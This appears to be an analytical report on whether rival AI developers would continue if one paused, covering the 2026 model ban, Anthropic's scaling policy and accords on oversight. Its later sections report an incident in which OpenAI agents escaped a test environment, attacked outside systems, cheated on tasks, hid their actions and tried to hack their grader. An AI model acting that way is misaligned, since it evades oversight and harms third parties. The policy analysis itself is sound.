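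The post concludes that GLM-5.2 took most of the lost share, rising from nothing to 6.7 percent in two weeks. This exaggerates the rise, because the figures seem to leave out Z.ai's previous model, which already had nearly 2 percent. The cause is also hard to identify, because Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. A good open-weight model at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8 would have attracted customers even without the order.

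Data from Ramp, a business payments company, show no loss of customers. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's was almost unchanged at 39.5 percent (Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*). Anthropic's share reached 43.5 percent in July and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8 percent in August. These figures include any business that pays Anthropic anything, so one that moved most of its work to OpenAI but kept a small Claude subscription would still count as a customer.

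Some individuals switched. Shipper had split his work about evenly between Claude and OpenAI's Codex before the ban, and moved almost entirely to Codex after it. On July 12, the programmer Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. By then the uncertainty came largely from Anthropic's own changing usage limits for subscribers.

When Fable returned, few businesses used it much. In the following month, it made up 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25 percent of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to Fable's price, about twice Sol's. Fable may also have lost its early momentum because of the ban, but Ramp's data cannot separate the two effects.

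The ban's more lasting effect may be on foreign customers' trust. An industry source told Axios that these customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought the government could switch it off. Chen and Soni's sources also thought the ban had increased demand for GLM-5.2, but one expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some tasks to the Chinese model and keeping the rest where they were. Large companies usually need several months to switch AI systems, so most could not have done so before the 18-day ban ended.

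No other developer visibly hurried out a model to replace Fable. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a test of business documents in which Fable 5 had an Elo score of 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. The gap between Fable and GLM-5.2 implies that Fable would win about 86 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 was better at fine-tuning other models, scoring 34.3 percent to Fable's 30.7.

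OpenAI was the developer most likely to benefit from the halt, but the government held it back too. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it first released the model only to selected partners. Officials approved a broad launch around July 8. The limited release came on the same day as the partial return of Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The third premise of the argument against a halt is that rivals have a motive to go on and nobody prevents them, but in this case the government restrained a rival for about 12 days.

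The order did not cover training. Its most direct effect on Anthropic's research was probably that foreign employees could not use the company's best model for two weeks. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter of June 26 restored their access. Anthropic also had to assign people to build the new filter and deal with the government. Nobody has published a measurement of the time it lost. The company launched Sonnet 5 as the ban was ending and Opus 5 on July 24, so its releases did not visibly stall, but it may have finished most of the work on both models before June.

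### What a real test would need

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the largest version | 9 months | A copy by two students after 6 months |
| Claude, 2022 | Release | About a year | ChatGPT |
| Mythos, 2026 | General release | From April | Other models, for finding flaws but not for the hardest attacks |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Access in one country | About 4 weeks | Often ChatGPT itself, through workarounds |
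| OpenAI board crisis, 2023 | The chief executive's job | 5 days | Microsoft offered to hire the staff |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | One customer's contracts | From February | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access worldwide | About 18 days | Mostly older models, including Anthropic's own |

No leading developer stopped training for long in any of these cases. OpenAI's suspension of frontier training in August 2026 and Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks come closer, but both companies remained competitors, and their rivals had good reason to expect the interruptions to end.

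A halt would also have to be long for outsiders to detect its effect. On Epoch AI's combined index, the best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 156.6 in February 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, 18 days of progress adds less than a point, while the margin of error on each model's score is several points. Even if a rival's progress slowed by a fifth for a year, its score would end up only about 2.6 points lower than it otherwise would have. Researchers could narrow the margin of error by combining many models and tests, but a pause of a few weeks would probably still be undetectable.

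In a proper test, a leading developer would halt its large training runs, and the experiments that prepare for them, for longer than its usual lead over its rivals, which might mean a year for an American company. Inspectors would confirm that its chips were idle or record who rented them. Before the halt, independent researchers would publish forecasts of when each rival would reach particular levels of capability, measured by tests that developers could not train for. The researchers could then see whether rivals reached those levels early or late.

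Researchers studying the effect of a halt would need to track where the company's staff and customers went, since a rival might speed up because it hired the company's engineers, or it might have improved anyway. A single halt could not settle the question, because a new technique or a change in government policy in the same year might also affect rivals' progress. A finding about one company also would not apply to a halt by all American developers.

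Companies could improve the evidence without halting for a year. OpenAI knows which runs and experiments it suspended in August, what its staff did instead, and how far its next model fell behind schedule. If it published those records, researchers could at least measure how much a pause delays the company that pauses. Researchers would need similar records from Anthropic and Google to learn whether those rivals sped up.

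## Whether leading laboratories set rules that others follow

The case for a careful developer staying at the frontier depends on its influence over other developers. Anthropic has tried to influence its rivals since 2023 and has left many documents that outsiders can use to check which of its rules rivals adopted and which Anthropic later gave up.

### How the influence is supposed to work

In the November essay, Amodei expands on the race to the top. Besides attracting recruits and customers, a careful company can publish safety methods for other companies to use and detailed risk analyses that should help the public oversee the whole industry. He compares the effect on rivals to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions and people tend to underestimate it.

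His main evidence is still the story about recruits and the companies they turned down. He doesn't name the practices or the companies. A company can also become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it, and a rival might satisfy recruits with something that only looks similar.

These incentives should work best for practices that cost a company little. A rival can copy a published method for blocking dangerous requests fairly cheaply and protect its reputation by doing so. If it delays a model by three months for safety testing, it may impress some recruits, but its customers get a worse product in the meantime and may leave. Expensive practices should therefore spread much less, unless a government requires them.

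Amodei accepts that leading also speeds up the field, but he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a company that slowed down would lose only some of its influence, which weakens the case for being first in order to have influence.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were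 hard to specify.

Anthropic hoped other companies would adopt policies like its own, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws. In a post looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own by February 2025. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have now done so, and finds that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since turned parts of the idea into regulation.

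METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists common elements including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, a schedule for testing, and some form of internal accountability. The policies vary much more in what they require when the safeguards are not good enough.

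| Document | When a developer has to stop |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | When the safeguards for the next level of capability are not ready |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | No release if the risk is still "high" after safeguards, and no further development if it is still "critical" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | When safeguards are not ready, it either puts work on hold or takes extra precautions |
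| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | When the developer cannot keep risks below thresholds that it sets itself |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | When the developer judges the risks unacceptable under its own criteria |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No general rule, but large developers must publish a framework and follow it |

The idea that a developer should sometimes stop spread to other companies and at least one regulator, but each company still decides for itself how much risk is too much. SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this, partly because Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document.

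### Whether the others would have acted anyway

Anthropic published first, which fits Amodei's theory, but others were also urging companies to adopt or publish safety policies. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and publicly argued for them that September. The British government was preparing a summit on AI safety for November and asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI announced in October that it was working on its own policy. It might have been responding to Anthropic, ARC Evals or the British government, or it might have started earlier.

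Wording is slightly better evidence than timing. The British government's list of recommended practices for the summit began with "responsible capability scaling", which is close to Anthropic's term. OpenAI's framework had the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI does not seem to have adapted Anthropic's text. It used different terms, with a scorecard running from "low" to "critical", and included a category for persuasion that Anthropic's policy did not have. Internal drafts from OpenAI and Google would be more informative than their published documents, because they would show when the work began and whether anyone mentioned Anthropic's policy or a lost recruit.

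Competition for staff does not explain the later frameworks well. Most of them appeared around February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but METR had found policies from only 12 of them by the end of 2025. One of the other eight, Z.ai, has since co-written its framework for open-weight models.

Regulators would probably have acted without Anthropic. The European Parliament voted for rules on large AI models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic claims only that its principles "helped to inform" early AI policy, which seems about right. Officials wanted rules, and Anthropic and ARC Evals gave them a usable format. Most companies adopted that format after governments had asked them to.

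Anthropic had this influence without leading the field in capability. Its models were still clearly behind GPT-4 in September 2023. Its most successful attempt to set a standard therefore supports the footnote in Amodei's essay better than it supports the case for staying in the lead. But Anthropic did have to be a serious developer, because governments would have paid less attention to a safety policy from a company with no models to apply it to.

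Publishing a framework takes little effort, so a better test of Anthropic's influence is whether rivals adopted the safeguards it built to comply with its own. The main ones are classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced similar ones. It doesn't name them, and a company that fears being blamed for an attack would have its own reasons to build classifiers. But this is still the best evidence in Anthropic's account that a practice has spread despite its drawbacks.

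### The promise to pause

The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy was the commitment to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and Anthropic couldn't have the required safeguards in place. The pause would last until it could. Anthropic described this as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

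The commitment had exceptions from the beginning. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

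Other companies soon had similar clauses. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might follow its framework only if other developers adopted similar rules. In April OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

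Anthropic had moved first here as well. If the timing is evidence that its rivals copied the framework, it is also evidence that they copied the exception. A company that others imitate can therefore lead them to loosen their safeguards as well as to adopt them. The companies may instead have been responding separately to the same competition, but that could also explain the original frameworks.

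The rule came closest to a real test in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that its models had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. In the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, few employees could steal a model, and the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users with access to a model without safeguards. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company that sets its own standard can narrow it just before having to meet it.

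### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment. Its main argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic also gives more practical reasons. It had expected the thresholds to be clear enough that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

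Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and it would eventually need some safeguards that a single company could not achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

GovAI also says the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It decided that the model could not, but acknowledged that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

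Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause because it cannot count on rivals to match it. If the race to the top worked well for expensive commitments, rivals would have matched the promise and Anthropic could have kept it. Anthropic now concludes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. That position is reasonable, but it implies that setting an example is not enough for the measures that matter most in an emergency.

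### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its ASL-3 protections unconditionally, but stronger measures, such as security against theft by most states, are now recommendations for the industry. An appendix to its policy sets out what it will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

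| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
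| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic will seldom be able to tell that it is in the first situation, because the American companies are only months apart and cannot see each other's unreleased models. A single careless competitor rules out the second situation. The promise in the last row turns the race to the top into a rule that Anthropic applies to itself, and GovAI, in its analysis, urges other companies to copy it. But the promise covers only safeguards that would burden Anthropic no more than they burden the competitor, and it does not oblige Anthropic to wait for those safeguards.

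The rewrite also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals, such as keeping and analysing records of all Anthropic's critical AI development. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including any internal ones that could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems are dangerous anyway.

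Anthropic's version history (2026) lists three more revisions by the end of May, none of which restored the duty to pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The May revision changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

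The two people who analysed the rewrite for GovAI disliked it at first but came to view it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in such a structured way. But they thought an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. They did not expect the same effect from a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends a release.

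They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They thought Anthropic's argument implied that it should campaign harder for regulation, because a company that says only collective action can solve the problem should be working to bring it about.

Some critics were much harsher. They had understood the old policy as a binding promise, and some had heard Anthropic's employees describe it that way. They argue that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Defenders of the rewrite reply that the policy always had exceptions and that its purpose was to lead to regulation. Those exceptions existed, but in a footnote. Version 3.0 describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, so the critics had grounds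 for their reading.

Broken promises also make it harder for a company to influence others. A rival considering an expensive safeguard has less reason to follow Anthropic's lead if it expects Anthropic to abandon the safeguard later.

### From embedded evaluators to the White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei announced another practice that he hoped other companies would adopt. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, but Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

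On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

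1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

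The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows for the measures to become law one day. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

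Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". Its layer on outside evaluators resembles his proposal and appeared within weeks of it. But the accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, who need not work inside the company or have an employee's access. The internal team and the board committee look more like ordinary corporate auditing than like anything in Amodei's plan for evaluators.

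The essay and the accord also had a common cause. Amodei wrote the September essay partly because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to this run of failures. The White House might well have asked for outside audits even if Amodei had never suggested them. If other signatories gave outsiders the same access as Anthropic does, that would be better evidence of his influence, because the accord does not require it.

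### What Anthropic's evaluators can do

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish.

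The developer can still remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first under this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

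Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible aim for a company that hopes to influence its rivals' safety practices without improving their capabilities. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement. That is harder when METR finds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

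The blogger SE Gyges objected to the plan before it began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has also disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would count as independent under the rules for accountants.

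The comparison with banks seems too strong, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. However, METR has told the public about redactions that a company reporting on itself could have kept secret. If other companies copy the practice, they will probably also copy Anthropic's power to redact, unless a law sets the terms.

### The Paris Call

Another agreement followed in November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the earlier efforts it builds on. Nine governments signed, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, but the United States and China did not. Nine companies also signed, according to the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign the Paris agreement.

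Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with their existing practices and arrangements. A company could therefore keep this promise without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power.

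The most specific promise in the Paris Call is that the companies signing it will have mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the four layers of the White House Accord and would make a pause easier to carry out. But the Paris Call does not say when a developer must use these mechanisms, which Anthropic had tried to specify for its own models in its original policy.

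## What developers, employees, legislators and the public say

Whether other developers would carry on after one halted depends partly on what people believe. A company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop, and a senator who thinks a pause is impossible is unlikely to draft a law requiring one. Testimony, petitions and polls are evidence of these beliefs. They can't show that the beliefs are true, but even false beliefs can affect what developers and legislators do.

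### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, using thematic analysis to look for assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. The three recurring assumptions were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with the country's values and interests.

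William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms were widely available and people could send software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. Both points are fair, but they apply only to knowledge and copies that already exist, not to the next frontier model, whose developer will need tens of thousands of chips like Nvidia's.

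At a hearing he chaired in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in March asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that Blumenthal saw the danger but set aside slowing AI down because he believed it was inevitable, a belief the industry had encouraged.

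Witnesses and senators said similar things, but the quotations don't show who persuaded whom. Senator Cory Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did so at the third. Blumenthal's gold rush metaphor suggests another reason to doubt that a pause would happen, namely money and a lack of rules, and senators can make rules. Leach coded the testimony alone and does not report how many senators talked this way. The witness counts are also inconsistent. Leach describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom only eight are labeled simply as industry and another five combined industry with research or had left it.

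Blumenthal had doubts about a pause but still wanted strict rules. In September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence, as Altman had suggested at the first hearing. Congress did not pass the proposal.

Leach also points out that industry representatives called AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. If regulation can hold AI back, governments can slow it. The witnesses could answer that American rules would slow only American companies. That argument relies on foreign competition, so it depends on how far behind foreign companies are and whether their governments would accept similar rules.

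### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Other signatories included Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 warning about the difficulty of stopping superintelligence.

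The signatories believe their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They think society may therefore need the option to gain time. But they say "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

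The statement is good evidence that many people who build frontier models, including the heads of research at competing companies, think a coordinated slowdown may become necessary. It is not a survey, and nobody knows what the employees who did not sign think. The companies' leaders also risked little by signing, because the statement does not commit them to anything. Several of them decide when their own companies train new models, so they help create the pressure they describe.

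Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more hopeful reason for signing, which was to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two developers might each be willing to stop but carry on because neither knows that the other is willing.

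The earlier game between developers A and B, with the same payoffs, shows when this kind of knowledge matters. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and A thinks B will stop with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is −28(1 − *p*) if it stops and −12*p* − 20(1 − *p*) if it builds, so stopping is better for A if *p* is above 0.4.

| Chance of disaster | How likely B must be to stop before A prefers to stop |
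|---|---|
| 5% | A prefers to build even if B is certain to stop |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |

A public statement could lead developers to stop by raising each one's estimate of the other's willingness to stop, but only if they think the danger is large. Their beliefs about the danger matter at least as much as their beliefs about each other. A developer that raises its estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 percent needs much less reassurance about its rival.

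### The chief executives change their position

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He also described the coming period as "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents were cheating on the tasks OpenAI had assigned them and hid what they were doing.

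On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress and gave this incident as one of his two reasons. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

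Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

So he mainly changed his view of how useful a delay would be. He still expects Chinese developers to continue, and he warned that they would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than their lead. In January he treated foreign competition as a reason not to slow substantially, but by September he treated it as a limit on how long a slowdown could last. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the democracies probably could not gain the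 year or two he wants unless China also slowed down.

The other chief executives responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Altman also promised to give outside evaluators the access Amodei had proposed, and said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

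President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government was hostile too. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. But Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and Guo may have been objecting mainly to that, so we can't tell from his answer whether China would slow down under an agreement that also bound the United States. Berkowitz saw no sign of similar alarm among Chinese developers. That is more discouraging than Guo's answer, because governments rarely restrain an industry over a danger nobody in it takes seriously.

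In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI would be infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Only the first concerns whether others would continue. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Its rivals could continue in that case too, so he evidently does not think the prospect of rivals taking Anthropic's place is a decisive objection to stopping alone.

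The companies' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. But earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would be back on the previous year's schedule 12 weeks after the stoppage began.

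Anthropic has also offered to slow down by waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too small a slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

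### What the public and AI researchers want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that concern has grown during the year, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October.

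The argument about China seems to persuade politicians more than voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which describes another poll from September, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) similarly found that most of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June supported measures to make AI safe and rejected both an outright ban and a complete absence of rules.

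A majority can still support a pause if the survey question describes it as temporary. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported the idea. Of the respondents, 67 percent supported it, 16 percent opposed it and the rest were unsure. The question did not mention China or specify whether every company would have to pause, so the result is poor evidence of support for a unilateral halt.

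Many people also support pausing a technology they expect to arrive anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), a majority of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute organised the 2023 letter, so it has an interest in the result. The two answers are consistent, because people can want to prevent something they think is likely. Blumenthal's prediction that a pause would not happen was therefore not by itself a reason to stop considering one.

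AI researchers were more divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About a third chose a rate slower than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one. These answers are three years old and predate the events that changed Amodei's mind. The employees' statement is more recent, but only people who agreed with it signed it.

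Public opinion affects AI development mainly through elections and legislators. Before the midterm elections, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to act on AI, according to Berkowitz, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. But voters who wanted AI to slow down had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

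### Whether talk of inevitability makes itself true

Some critics think the belief that nobody can stop AI is one of the causes of the race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson call the idea of a race with China a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. If American officials think they are in a race, they invest more and remove safety rules. Chinese officials see this as a threat and invest more, which the Americans take as proof that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson add that the race gives companies an excuse for neglecting safety.

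Something like this happened in the Cold War. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief helped to start an American build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles because by then the programme had other supporters and justifications.

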